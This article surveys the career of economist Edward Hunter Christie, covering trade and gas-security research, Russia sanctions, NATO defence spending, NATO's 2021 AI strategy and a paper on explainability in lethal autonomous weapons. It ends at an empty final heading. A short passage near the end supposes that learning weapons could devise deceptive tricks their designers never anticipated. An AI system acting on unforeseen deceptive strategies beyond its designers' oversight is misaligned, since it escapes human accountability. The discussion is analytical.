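# Edward Hunter Christie: career as an economist, NATO official and defence researcher

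## From trade economist to NATO's defence economist, 2002–2019

Edward Hunter Christie is an economist who worked on trade and energy in Vienna, served as a NATO official from 2014 to 2020, and was lead consultant for the alliance's first strategy on artificial intelligence in 2021. His career is interesting partly because NATO's first internal papers on military AI came from an economist, and partly because his subjects changed along with European policy, as gas contracts and export figures became matters of national security. Most of the dates come from the biography *Edward Hunter Christie* by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, the Helsinki research institute where he later worked, and are probably based on what he told the institute.

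NATO's member states, known as Allies, make its decisions and keep delegations at its headquarters in Brussels. The International Staff, made up of civilian officials, advises and supports those delegations. A defence economist on that staff studies what states spend on their armed forces, what they can afford, and what the spending buys. Spending is the easiest of these to count. NATO has published a yearly compendium of its members' spending since 1963, using one common definition, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Measures of what the forces can do are much scarcer, and the article lists only Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway as having chosen to publish theirs.

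### Vienna and the gravity model

Christie took a master's degree in economics at the London School of Economics in 2003. The Finnish biography dates his research post at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies to 2002–2010, but he had already been there for a research stay in 2001. *Potential Trade in Southeast Europe* (Christie, 2002) reported work from that stay and came out while he was still a student in London.

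The paper asked how much the countries of southeast Europe would trade with each other, and with the European Union, if the wars of the 1990s had not distorted their economies. Christie used a gravity model, the standard tool for such questions, which borrows its form from Newton's law of gravitation. Trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the distance between them:

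M = k · Y₁^β · Y₂^γ · D^δ

Here M is the value of one country's imports from the other, Y₁ is the importer's GDP, Y₂ is the exporter's GDP, D is the distance between the capitals and k is a constant. The exponents in Newton's law are fixed, but economists have to estimate those in the trade version from data. Christie used 5,211 observations of imports between pairs of OECD and formerly communist countries from 1996 to 1999. He got exponents of 0.87 for the importer's GDP, 1.01 for the exporter's and −1.21 for distance, which means that doubling the distance cuts trade by about 57%.

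He then added dummy variables, which record yes-or-no conditions such as whether both countries belong to the same trade bloc. Pairs of EU members traded about 2.2 times as much as their size and distance alone would imply.

The paper's useful findings are the trade flows that its model failed to predict. In 1999 Bosnia-Herzegovina imported $595 million of goods from Croatia, but the model's baseline predicted $14 million. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) imported $122 million from Macedonia, compared with a predicted $5 million. Croatia and Yugoslavia, neighbours with nearly the same language, each imported less than $25 million from the other. A dummy variable for southeast Europe as a whole had no significant effect by 1999, and Christie concluded that southeast Europe was no longer a single region for trade. It had at least two parts, with the division running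 through Bosnia.

He also modelled a scenario in which employment in these countries rose to central European levels and all of them joined the EU. Yugoslav imports from Germany would then rise from $405 million to about $2 billion, but imports from Croatia only from $19 million to $84 million. Christie worried that the former Yugoslavia would become a group of small neighbouring economies that traded mainly outside the region, and he doubted that a regional free-trade area would be enough to prevent this. He cautioned that these figures were not forecasts. The model takes GDP as given, so it cannot show exports making a country richer.

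Fritz Breuss and Peter Egger objected to this method in 1999, arguing that the margins of error in such estimates are so wide that calling a trade flow "below potential" often means nothing. Christie answered that the comparison is still worth making for particular flows if one knows the local circumstances. That seems fair for Bosnia and Croatia, where actual trade was some forty times the prediction. It helps less with Bulgaria's trade with Austria, where he judged the gap insignificant.

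In one experiment in the paper, Christie replaced distance with actual transport time. This improved the fit only slightly, even though distance does not capture border delays, which made up 26 of the nearly 60 hours goods took between Bulgaria and Germany. He went on to apply a gravity model to services in *Trade Flows in Southeast Europe* (2004).

### Russian gas

In January 2009, during a dispute with Ukraine, Russia stopped all gas shipments through that country for about two weeks, including gas for European customers outside the dispute. In *Energy Vulnerability and EU-Russia Energy Relations*, Christie (2009) asked how an importing country should measure its exposure to supply cuts, given that they may be deliberate.

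Existing indices mostly added up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so that reliance on one big supplier gave a high score. Christie showed that this amounts to assuming that a shortfall twice as large does four times the damage, and he saw no reason to believe it. He preferred a measure from finance called expected shortfall, which counts only the bad cases. With two suppliers, the bad cases are that both fail or that the larger one fails. If each fails independently with probability p, and the smaller supplier's share is S, then

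expected shortfall = p − p(1 − p) · S

In a hypothetical country with two gas suppliers, each with a 10% chance of failing, the measure comes to 8.2% of supplies if the smaller supplier provides a fifth of the gas, and 5.5% if the two have equal shares. A plain average of missing gas would be 10% in both cases, so it would not reflect the benefit of diversifying. Christie proposed combining the measure with the country's dependence on imports, its GDP and the amount of gas it needs per euro of output to calculate an expected loss in money.

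Christie supplied the components of that last function but not the function itself, and he had only one case to begin calibrating it. That case was Bulgaria, which had little gas in storage when the cut came in cold weather. A press report put the country's loss at €250 million. Christie calculated that this was 0.9% of annual GDP, or 23% of normal output over the two weeks, but noted that it was unclear how the loss had been estimated. Austria, which had fuller storage and other suppliers, was essentially unharmed.

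Christie modelled the supplier as a state that wants both profits and political control over its customers, and that can use a supply cut, or the threat of one, as a bargaining chip. Most of the literature treated supply failures as chance events, equally likely for every customer. But a threat works best on a customer who would suffer most from a cut, so vulnerability makes a cut more likely as well as more damaging.

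This led him to oppose the usual case for Nord Stream, the pipeline then planned from Russia to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Extra routes help if pipes break or a transit country is unreliable. They make matters worse if the supplier is the danger, because Russia could cut off gas to Poland while still collecting payments from Germany. He wanted more storage, more connections between national networks, and a rule that no member state's energy project may increase another's vulnerability. He also wanted the EU to adjust its carbon market, which was pushing countries towards gas.

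The other half of his energy work dealt with bargaining power. Gazprom, Russia's gas export monopoly, negotiated with each European company separately and was the only party that knew the terms of every deal. Christie suggested that an EU agency collect and share this information. In *Vulnerability and Bargaining Power in EU-Russia Gas Relations* (2011), Christie, Baev and Golovko again recommended connecting networks and pooling the buyers' bargaining power.

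All of this rests on a view of Russia that the 2009 article assumes without proving, and that not every government shared. Before the 2022 invasion, the newer EU members regarded their dependence on Russian gas as a significant risk but the older ones did not, according to *Two decades of changing dependency on Russian gas in Central and Eastern Europe* (2024). The study found that new infrastructure helped countries diversify, but that reducing demand got little attention. Christie had correctly told Europeans to expect more cuts, including to countries other than Ukraine. Astrov and Hanzl-Weiss (2025), in *The European gas market*, a study from his old institute in Vienna, list Russia's supply cuts among the reasons the gas trade with the EU has effectively collapsed. Europe absorbed the shock mainly by using less energy, and only to a small extent by importing more gas from elsewhere.

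### Railways, then NATO

*EU natural gas demand* (Christie, 2010) describes Christie as a research partner of an institute at the University of Turku in Finland and lists transport economics among his main fields, which may help to explain his next job. From 2010 to 2014 he worked for a major European industry association, which the Finnish biography does not name. The College of Europe identifies it as the Community of European Railway and Infrastructure Companies and gives his post as chief economist. Encompass, a magazine on European affairs, adds that he started there as senior economic adviser. None of these three sources describes his work there.

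Christie joined NATO in 2014 as Defence Economist. The alliance's previous Senior Defence Economist, Adrian Kendry, had served from 2001 until early 2014, according to the University of York. Encompass reports that Christie wrote assessments and gave briefings for the Secretary General's office and the Allied delegations on defence economics and on how economic developments affect international security. Normandie pour la Paix, a French peace forum where he later spoke, also mentions strategic foresight and work on Russia and Ukraine among his NATO roles. He remained defence economist until 2019, when he moved to the new Innovation Unit.

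The briefings were for readers inside the alliance. Outsiders can judge only the work he published under his own name in those years, which does not represent NATO policy.

### Sanctions on Russia

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. From July, the United States and the EU restricted exports of arms and advanced oil equipment to Russia and barred major Russian banks, energy firms and arms makers from most Western borrowing. In *The Design and Impact of Western Economic Sanctions against Russia*, Christie (2016) judged these measures against the instructions given to the officials who designed them.

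Those instructions required that the cost to Russia be "significant, but not catastrophic", that the cost to the EU be much lower, and that no member state bear too much of it. Governments also wanted to be able to tighten or lift the measures easily. Stopping Russian gas imports would have failed most of these tests. Financial sanctions passed them, since EU banks held 74% of all international bank claims on Russia, while Russia made up just 0.9% of those banks' foreign claims.

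Measuring the damage was harder, because the oil price collapsed at about the same time. The International Monetary Fund had estimated that sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions would initially take 1 to 1.5% off Russian GDP. Christie checked whether that was plausible by adding up rough estimates for 2015:

| Influence on Russian growth in 2015 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Underlying growth | +1.0 |
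| Fall in the oil price | −4.8 |
| Sanctions | −1.5 |
| State spending from reserves | +1.9 |
| Sum | −3.4 |
| Actual growth | −3.7 |

The sum is close to the actual figure. But Christie used the 1.5 points for sanctions as an input rather than deriving them, and a one-point error in the oil estimate would account for most of that amount. He called the exercise highly simplified and said a full model of the Russian economy would do better. For the EU, he cited a European Commission estimate of a 0.25% loss of GDP.

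Christie concluded from the timing of events that the sanctions had "partly" changed Russia's behaviour. The first sanctions, in July 2014, did not stop Russia from stepping up its involvement and helping to destroy a Ukrainian force at Ilovaisk in late August. After the EU and the US tightened the sanctions on 12 September, Russia held back from seizing the port of Mariupol, although it had the military advantage. In February 2015, with further sanctions ready, it again stopped after winning at Debaltseve. Christie thought that earlier and somewhat stronger measures might have achieved more.

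The argument relies on things that did not happen, and there are other possible causes. President Obama was openly considering sending weapons to Ukraine at the time of the second episode, which Christie mentions as an open question. He also concedes that reliable information about the Kremlin's thinking is hard to find.

Other writers read the same period differently, though not in reply to him. Emma Ashford of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the sanctions had hurt Russia without coercing it, and called the policy a failure. *The Empire Strikes Back* (2016), an article in the journal *Europe-Asia Studies*, found that Western pressure had made the Russian elite more cohesive. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *Evaluating Western Sanctions on Russia* (2016) quotes the American diplomat Victoria Nuland as telling senators that the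 readiness to go further had probably deterred Russia from taking more land.

Ashford and Christie disagree largely because they judge the sanctions by different tests. Ashford asks whether Russia reversed course, which it did not, while Christie asks whether it would otherwise have gone further, which nobody can observe. Fewer people dispute his complaint about timing than his claim about restraint. Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre on hybrid threats, published *Sanctions against Russia* (2022) three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The paper cites Christie's article and likewise calls the 2014 sanctions a partial success that came too late to make the West credible.

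### Who could afford 2%?

The other subject of his NATO years was money for defence. At their summit in Wales in 2014, the Allies that spent less than 2% of GDP on defence promised to "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". To see what that involves, take a hypothetical country with a GDP of €400 billion that spends 1.2%, or €4.8 billion. The guideline asks for €8 billion, so the country must find another €3.2 billion every year. (In 2025 NATO set a new target of 5% of GDP, as Fiott (2025) notes.)

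Governments often said they could not afford higher defence spending, and Christie tested how far budgets explained their behaviour. In *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Europe*, first published online in 2017, Christie (2019) introduced an indicator called fiscal capacity, which is how much a government could raise total public spending while keeping its debt below 60% of GDP, the limit in EU rules. He included it in a statistical model of European defence spending from 2007 to 2016, together with each country's distance from Russian forces. He measured that distance using seven places where Russia had stationed or deployed troops, including Kaliningrad, Pskov, Sevastopol and Donetsk.

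Fiscal capacity explained changes in defence spending better than simpler economic measures such as growth forecasts. Countries closer to Russian forces also increased their spending more, and those with a land border with Russia increased it even more. *Exploring the speed of change*, a later study he wrote with a colleague, also found larger increases nearer to Russia.

In November 2017 he set out the policy consequences for a wider audience in *Do European Allies have the economic and fiscal capacity to fulfill their NATO commitments?*, an article on the blog of the Martens Centre, the think tank of the European People's Party. The article gives his NATO title and carries a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect those of NATO or Allied governments.

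Christie's answer to the question in the paper's title was mostly yes. He looked at the 17 Allies in the EU that were still below 2%. The IMF projected that public debt would fall as a share of GDP in all 17 by 2022. Seven were already under the 60% debt limit, and Germany and the Netherlands were projected to join them. He argued that these nine could reach 2% by borrowing alone. The other eight could reach it too, but would have to raise taxes or cut other spending if they also wanted their debts to fall as projected. He singled out Italy, Portugal, Belgium and Spain as the hardest cases because they combined very high debts with defence budgets far below the guideline.

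A calculation by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in *Trump's NATO Spending Demands Will Spur EU Deficit Battle*, looks much gloomier. It found that 10 of the 21 EU members of NATO it counted would have broken the EU's other budget rule, which limits the yearly deficit to 3% of GDP, if they had spent 2% of GDP on defence in 2016. Only three actually broke it that year. Allowing for the boost to growth from the extra spending, Italy, Slovenia and Slovakia would have stayed within the limit after all, but only just.

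The two results are compatible, because Christie measured room under the debt limit and looked five years ahead, while the American figure assumes that governments make the whole increase in a single year. Still, the comparison shows a weakness in his case. He mentions the 3% rule, but his indicator leaves it out, and a country with modest debts can still break it if it pays for new brigades entirely by borrowing. A gradual increase would ease that problem. Another weakness, which he could not have foreseen, is that the debt projections predate the 2020 pandemic and the government borrowing that followed.

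## NATO's Innovation Unit and its first AI strategy, 2019–2021

In 2019, Christie joined NATO's Innovation Unit, whose job was to help the Allies adopt new technology faster. He was its deputy head when he left NATO in 2020. According to Christie (2022), in *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence*, NATO created the unit in 2019 within its Emerging Security Challenges Division, along with a separate unit for data policy. Soare (2021), in *Innovation as Adaptation*, gives 2020 as the founding year, but Christie's date is probably right because he worked there.

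NATO had worked on cyber defence since 2008 but began to deal with emerging technologies more broadly only in 2019 (Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro, *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). That December its leaders agreed a roadmap for seven fields, including AI, autonomy and data (NATO, *Innovation and technology*, 2026). France had already presented an AI strategy for its armed forces. The European Commission left military uses out of its AI white paper of February 2020, so NATO could not simply borrow from it (Hill, *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, 2020).

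### The white papers and the American commission

In 2020 NATO staff prepared two white papers, internal policy papers meant to inform later decisions by the Allies. The Aspen Institute Central Europe, a policy institute in Prague, calls Christie the "lead author" of both in a notice. The Martens Centre calls him "the author" of the one on AI and does not mention the other. "Lead author" is the more cautious description, since it allows that colleagues contributed. The sources also disagree about the subject of the second paper. The Aspen notice lists it as autonomous technologies, while Lucarelli and colleagues list it as autonomous weapons, a much narrower category that would exclude, for example, a driverless supply truck.

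NATO published neither paper, so the best guides to Christie's thinking at the time are three shorter texts that came out between November 2020 and March 2021.

In 2020 Christie also served as the liaison between the Innovation Unit and the staff of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up this temporary body of 15 commissioners to recommend an AI policy for American government and society as a whole. Christie mentions the role in an endnote to his 2022 article but does not describe the work. His 2021 book chapter draws on the commission's recommendations, including a call for coordinated data sharing.

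### An economist's account of AI

NATO published the first of the three texts in its magazine, *NATO Review*, on 24 November 2020. The byline gives the author's post, deputy head of the Innovation Unit, but no name. Christie ended his NATO service in that post, and he makes the same case about software development in his book chapter, so the article is almost certainly his.

The article uses a classification from the American think tank RAND, which sorts military AI by how tightly people control the setting it runs in and how much harm a failure could do. Enterprise AI runs in offices, for example in accounting or personnel systems, where a failure puts nobody in immediate danger. Operational AI runs in the field, for example in the control software of an unmanned vehicle, and a failure can kill. Mission-support AI falls between them and includes logistics, maintenance and intelligence work.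 Christie suggested that these categories could help set priorities for adopting AI and for writing principles on its use. The mission-support category is a weak point because it groups a program that orders spare parts with one that interprets intelligence.

The article next applies to AI the traditional economic view that output results from labour, capital and materials. For AI, the labour is specialist talent, the capital is computing and storage, and the main material is data. Christie argued that these are mostly complements, so more of one adds little without the others, though he conceded that some trade-offs exist. A ministry gains little from buying a data centre, for example, if it cannot hire engineers to use it. Unlike his papers on trade and gas, the article contains no estimates, so readers cannot tell how strong the effect is.

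He also rejected the popular comparison of data with oil. Data, like oil, must be extracted and refined, but its supply grows as organisations produce more, and one dataset cannot replace another as one barrel of oil can. A million photographs of container ships, for example, cannot be used to train a program to recognise tanks. Armed forces therefore have to digitise their own activities and manage the resulting data, from collection and storage to checks for errors and bias.

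Christie favoured the software industry's "agile" methods for AI projects over the "waterfall" development that armed forces traditionally use for major equipment. In waterfall development, the customer fixes detailed requirements and the builder finishes each stage before starting the next. An agile team starts from a loosely stated problem, gives users an early version and keeps revising it.

Christie argued that engineering and rules on responsible use help each other. For example, the principle of governability holds that people must be able to stop a system that misbehaves. Engineers can turn this into a requirement that the system detect unintended consequences and let an operator disengage it or switch it off. Designing and testing for that requirement then makes the principle more precise. The argument is convincing for governability and reliability, which can be tested in a laboratory.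 It is less helpful for accountability, because law and the chain of command determine which officer answers for a mistake.

### Obstacles to adoption

In January 2021, the Martens Centre published Christie's conceptual note *Artificial Intelligence and Western Defence Policy*. In it, he asked how Western nations could make the most of AI for defence. He counted every member of NATO or the EU as Western, so the note also covered countries such as Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO.

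The book chapter is more detailed. It came out of an online conference in November 2020 that the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian institute, helped to organise, and the book is dated March 2021 (Istituto Affari Internazionali, 2021). Many writers on military AI imagined armies that already had it and asked what would follow, such as battles that move too fast for human decisions. Christie thought these worries valid, but expected adopting AI to be harder than these imagined futures suggested.

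Christie argued that if states expect AI to take over most tactical fighting, each major power will fear that its rivals will soon decide faster, and will loosen human control to keep up. In that case, he argued, states with less potential to build such weapons will call for treaties to restrict them, and the leading powers will be less keen. Governments had taken roughly these positions at UN talks on autonomous weapons, so he concluded that they already expected something like this. The inference is loose, since a government can also oppose such weapons on moral or legal grounds.

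He nevertheless expected people to keep supervising combat missions, mainly because machines might not cope alone with every real situation, and commanders would then refuse to trust them with certain tasks. He expected international norms to matter less. Because this forecast depends on the limits of the technology, the safeguard it describes weakens as the machines improve.

The rest of the chapter covers four practical obstacles. Approval procedures in defence favour predictability, which agile development does not offer. NATO's communications agency and the innovation hub at Allied Command Transformation, the command that plans the alliance's military modernisation, already used agile methods, but Christie wrote that the concepts were "unfamiliar or unknown" in many other parts of NATO. He left open how far agile methods should extend to major weapons, or to budgeting and procurement.

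The first step in adopting AI is to hire experts in fairly large numbers, although people associate AI with job losses. Defence ministries have to compete for these experts despite slow hiring and rigid rules on pay and tenure. Christie also wanted to train existing staff, such as logistics managers and legal advisers, and to teach senior officials what AI would mean for their own decisions.

The third obstacle is sharing data between countries. The EU's data protection regulation does not cover defence, but some member states have extended all or part of it to defence in their own laws, so the rules vary from one Ally to the next. Christie suggested that governments could agree on common goals for sharing and each adjust its own law. He also passed on an idea from an engineer, Mark Shiffer, called "model sharing", in which one country trains a model on its data and sends the model, but not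 the data, to a second country for further training. Christie said the process would need very tight management, but he thought it safe in principle because nobody could deduce the contents of a large training set by comparing the model before and after training. That claim is too strong, because researchers have reconstructed training examples from the changes that training makes to a model, so countries would still have to guard against leaks.

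Finally, civilian companies lead in AI, and many of them have little to do with defence. Christie described several ways for governments to reach them. The cheapest is a competition with a small prize. Specialised agencies called accelerators run many such competitions. Britain's awarded £36.8 million to 226 proposals in 2018/19, an average of about £163,000 each. On a larger scale, a state can invest in start-ups itself. Christie's example was In-Q-Tel, a fund set up by the CIA, which backs companies to develop products they can sell to both the government and other customers.

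Christie's favourite was a newer American scheme. The US Department of Defense had begun to screen private investors for ties to rival powers and to introduce those who passed to companies with sensitive technology. Christie proposed that several Allies build a common version. He hoped that patriotism, peer pressure and the prospect of profit would lead investors to give up undesirable ties in order to qualify. As he noted, the profit motive works only if the defence market is large enough, which is a demanding condition because, by his own account, civilian customers dominate these technologies.

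### The strategy of October 2021

After leaving NATO's staff, Christie founded the firm AI Policy Consulting. According to the Aspen Institute Central Europe, he was the lead consultant to NATO in 2021 for developing its AI strategy. Defence ministers agreed the strategy on 21 October 2021, along with NATO's first policy on the use of data (NATO, 2021). Four days later, *NATO Review* published an article about the strategy by Zoe Stanley-Lockman and Christie.

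NATO's public summary of the strategy sets out four aims: encourage responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption, protect the Allies' own AI, and guard against malicious use by others. The strategy's best-known part is a list of six principles that cover AI applications from development to use.

| Principle | What NATO and the Allies commit to |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Obey national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies |
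| Responsibility and accountability | Use judgment and care, and keep humans clearly responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI understandable and transparent enough for others to review and check |
| Reliability | Define what each application is for, and test its safety, security and robustness for those uses throughout its life |
| Governability | Detect and avoid unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
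| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data |

This text may trace back to Christie. The summary uses the same three levels as the 2020 article: enterprise, mission support and operational. It also calls for skilled staff, a sound data infrastructure and cooperation with private companies, three of the four subjects of his chapter, but does not mention the fourth, agile development. The definition of governability is nearly word for word the one in the article.

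But the levels come from RAND, and the article paraphrased principles that some Allies had already adopted. The wording on governability goes back to the US Department of Defense's principles of February 2020. According to the summary, the six principles draw on the Allies' own approaches and on work in international bodies. The 30 Allies then negotiated the text by consensus, so any of them could have blocked a sentence. No principle or phrase can safely be credited to the consultant. *NATO and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter Christie wrote with Amy Ertan that came out in December 2021, describes NATO's role as helping its members reach a consensus.

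In the 2020 article, Christie suggested that principles might take account of the different risks of office software and weapons. This suggestion had little visible effect on the summary, which applies all six principles to every type of AI and leaves differences in risk to "appropriate" risk or impact assessments before deployment.

### Vague principles and voluntary standards

Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan criticised the principles in *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. They wrote that each principle needs detailed guidance, which is hard to agree on because the members differ in their ethical views, their sense of threat and their infrastructure. They added that NATO has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards. The wording of the principles supports their point about guidance, since three of the six depend on the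 word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which the summary does not define.

NATO had already started on the guidance. In 2022 it set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each Ally nominates one expert from government, universities, industry or civil society. NATO asked the board to write practical toolkits and a certification standard. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects must periodically assess themselves against the principles, and NATO bodies must comply with the standard once it exists. Allied governments may adopt any of this "on a voluntary basis". The board also may not create "unnecessary barriers" to adoption. NATO evidently saw a possible conflict between rules and speed that the 2020 article had played down.

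The revised strategy of July 2024 keeps the six principles. NATO updated it mainly because generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, had spread quickly since 2021. NATO promises more standards and assessment templates, and a network of testing facilities across the alliance. Allies are to take "measurable steps" to build AI into their forces through NATO's defence planning process, but NATO intends only to recommend good practice on testing and certification. The revised strategy addresses the first complaint better than the second. NATO can bind its own agencies, but most of the forces that would use military AI belong to its members.

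### DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund

In October 2021 NATO also announced two new bodies that the Innovation Unit had designed. They resemble the accelerators and state investment funds in Christie's chapter, but his role in them is unclear. NATO dates their beginnings to June 2020, when he was still on the staff. He had left by the time of the announcement, and his 2022 article bases its description of the accelerator on interviews with people who still worked in the unit.

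The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, or DIANA, involves all the Allies. It selects companies by competition, gives them access to a network of test centres and national accelerators, and teaches them how to deal with military customers. The plan also included a database of trusted investors, much like the scheme he had proposed. The NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses, and Allies choose whether to join. Seventeen had joined by the announcement and were to provide up to €1 billion over 15 years. That averages about €67 million a year, or €4 million per country, which is very little compared with defence budgets. The plan also relied on private money, which governments would attract by sharing the risk and vetting the companies.

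Both were operating in late 2026. DIANA is now a NATO agency that runs competitions on defence and security problems. NATO (2026) reported that DIANA signed a memorandum with Ukraine on 29 October 2026 on developing and testing technology together. This was its first such agreement with a partner country, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026). Getting new products into service was still slow, so NATO leaders endorsed a plan in 2025 to do it within 24 months at most.

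The NATO Innovation Fund had operations and investments in 24 member states by June 2026, according to its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026). It checks companies against NATO's principles of responsible use before investing and reviews them every year afterwards. The fund can refuse to invest in a company that fails the check.

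## Research, industry and teaching since late 2021

After NATO adopted its AI strategy, Christie returned to research. He kept writing about military AI, but wrote increasingly about geoeconomics, the use of trade, investment, finance and technology as instruments of power between states.

Two of his affiliations from this period have no public dates. The Martens Centre lists him as a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and as one of its own research associates. Its notice covers his NATO service but not the 2021 strategy, so it probably dates from before the autumn of that year. The Prague Security Studies Institute (PSSI) announcement of him as a senior fellow mentions the strategy but not the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, which was publishing his work by 5 January 2022. He therefore probably joined PSSI in 2021. PSSI wanted his advice on military AI and his help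 with its research on Chinese companies in Western capital markets.

According to FIIA, he became a senior research fellow there in 2022. He studied how to measure and model geoeconomic power, as well as corporate geoeconomics, roughly how companies deal with rivalry between states. In 2023, twenty years after his master's degree, he received a joint doctorate from VUB and Belgium's Royal Military Academy. FIIA lists it as two titles, one in economics and one in social and military science, while the College of Europe, a postgraduate school of European studies, calls it a joint PhD. The title of his thesis does not appear in either biography.

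### Europe's gap with the United States

In March 2022 *European View*, the Martens Centre's journal, published Christie's article on defence cooperation in AI. He first described Europe's heavy reliance on the United States, which accounted for about 70% of NATO's defence spending, compared with about 20% for the Allies in the EU. He then compared the two sides in AI and in defence research.

| Measure | United States | EU |
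|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2020 | $23.6 billion | $2 billion |
| Defence research and development | about €90 billion (fiscal year 2021) | €8 billion (2020) |
| Share of the world's peer-reviewed AI publications, 2019 | 14.6% | 16.4% |

European researchers were keeping up but European investors were not, which Christie called an old problem that neither governments nor the EU had managed to fix. The Americans did lead by almost two to one in preprints, the papers that researchers post online before a journal reviews them. The defence comparison is rough, as he acknowledged, because he worked out the American figure from a later budget request and the American category includes testing and evaluation. All these numbers also predate the boom in generative AI, so they are a weak guide to Europe today. When he wrote, 21 of the EU's 27 members were in NATO, and there are now 23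 because Finland and Sweden have joined.

Allied countries' forces and systems also need to be able to work together, which is called interoperability, and Christie thought AI made this harder. Armed forces are still important customers in aerospace, but they account for a very small share of sales in computing, so defence ministries must either adapt to civilian products or pay a significant premium for military ones.

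His more interesting point is that the speed of software development makes it harder for Allies to coordinate. A new tank or aircraft takes years to develop, which gives governments time to agree on common requirements or buy the same model. A small team using agile methods can produce a working algorithm in weeks. If two Allies each build a program to spot vehicles in drone footage, but one sorts them by type and the other by the threat they pose, a joint headquarters cannot merge the results. If the two went to a NATO committee first, they would lose the speed that makes agile methods attractive. Copying a program from one country to another may not work either, for technical reasons. Christie observed that defence institutions had many excellent pilot projects but serious trouble extending them to a whole organisation, let alone the whole alliance.

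He described this trade-off well but did not say how to settle it, writing only that none of the difficulties was "insurmountable". His advice on investment is more definite. He wanted much more of it, public and private, and again cited In-Q-Tel, the CIA's fund, as an example. The fund's rationale is that a company living only on government contracts has limited room to grow, while one that ignores the government may find years later that its product cannot meet official requirements. Christie noted how much influence the fund had in Washington, since its chief executive and a former chief executive both sat on the American AI commission.

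He also recommended making full use of joint work with the United States. European governments could do more through the EU, he argued, but should prioritise work that complemented transatlantic efforts, since America "remains the indispensable ally for Europe's security".

That advice has held up less well than the advice to invest, because the value of joint programmes depends on the partner's commitment, while European spending on AI is useful whether the Americans stay or go. *A European Way of War Without the United States* (2026), published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, treats fighting without American help as an urgent operational problem because the Trump administration is backing away from Europe. It also argues that European forces atrophied because Europeans had been certain of that help. According to *Europe needs a defence leadership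 structure outside the EU and NATO* (Taylor, 2026), the American defence official Elbridge Colby told NATO ministers in February 2026 that the allies should take primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defence.

### Explainability in autonomous weapons

Christie returned to NATO's principles of responsible use in *Regulating lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2023), written with three co-authors, including Amy Ertan, with whom he had written the 2021 chapter on NATO and AI. They examined how strictly NATO should apply one of its six principles, explainability and traceability, to weapons that identify, select and attack human targets without human intervention. They wrote that no such weapon existed yet, but assumed that military need would make some kinds inevitable.

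They defined "traceable" and "explainable" more tightly than NATO does. A system is traceable if people can link its outputs to particular inputs, and explainable if they can also state the reason for the link. If an autonomous weapon fires at a truck, an investigator who finds that the engine's heat triggered it has traced the shot. To explain the shot, the investigator must also be able to say why the weapon took that heat as a sign of a military vehicle.

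Deep learning, the technique behind most image recognition, often fails the stricter test. The authors concluded that explainability is desirable but not essential. NATO promises that its AI will be "appropriately understandable", and the authors suggested that the appropriate level of understandability might be zero for some algorithms.

Their main reason is that opaque systems are sometimes more accurate than explainable ones. In combat, a less accurate weapon may kill civilians, whereas an explanation only helps people understand the error afterwards. Explanations could also leak and show an enemy how to attack the system. They expect the people who work with a system to trust it if it keeps getting things right, as radiologists already rely on software that nobody can fully explain.

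The accuracy argument undervalues explanations. Engineers who know why a weapon mistook a bus for a tank are more likely to prevent similar mistakes, which also saves lives. The paper concedes in a note that accuracy and explainability do not always conflict. Radiology is also a doubtful comparison, because a hospital usually learns whether the patient had cancer, while an army often cannot check who was in a building it has destroyed.

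There is also a legal objection to weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain, because a commander can plead that the outcome was unforeseeable. In *Performance or explainability*, the Asser Institute in The Hague describes work by Kwik and van Engers, who found it hard to hold people legally accountable for outcomes they could not reasonably have foreseen. *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, calls for explainability to be given higher priority, with Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza as a leading example.

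Christie and colleagues accept much of this. They write that accountability is difficult to enforce without traceability, and they want human judgement at every stage from design to use. That seems hard to reconcile with an appropriate level of zero.

The last part of the paper, a thought experiment about deception, raises the same difficulty. The laws of war allow ruses such as decoys and false radio messages. They forbid perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by pretending to have legal protection, for example by faking a surrender. The ban protects only people. A robot therefore may not fake a surrender to shoot soldiers, but it could lawfully fake one to destroy another robot, as could soldiers. A weapon that fights people would also have to recognise a genuine surrender, or at least cease fire and call for a human.

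The authors expected states to want weapons that can deceive, and thought that a weapon that learns by trial and error might find tricks its designers had never considered. Someone would then have to make sure that those tricks were lawful. The authors admitted that this seemed to require understanding how the system arrived at them, although they had been prepared to do without that understanding.

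They were cautious about treaties and saw the best prospects in the overlap between two proposals made at the UN talks in 2022, one from the United States and four allies and the other from ten other countries. Both would ban, for instance, weapons designed to attack civilians or to make attacks for which no human command would be responsible. They noted that existing law arguably forbids these already.

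The paper also gives rare detail on what NATO's drafters meant. They included security in the principle of reliability partly to cover electronic attacks that make a system malfunction or give away technical information. They meant "appropriate human–machine interaction", under governability, to include trust between a system and its operators. The paper cites no source for this, but Christie had been lead consultant for the strategy and presumably knew.

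### The economic security dilemma

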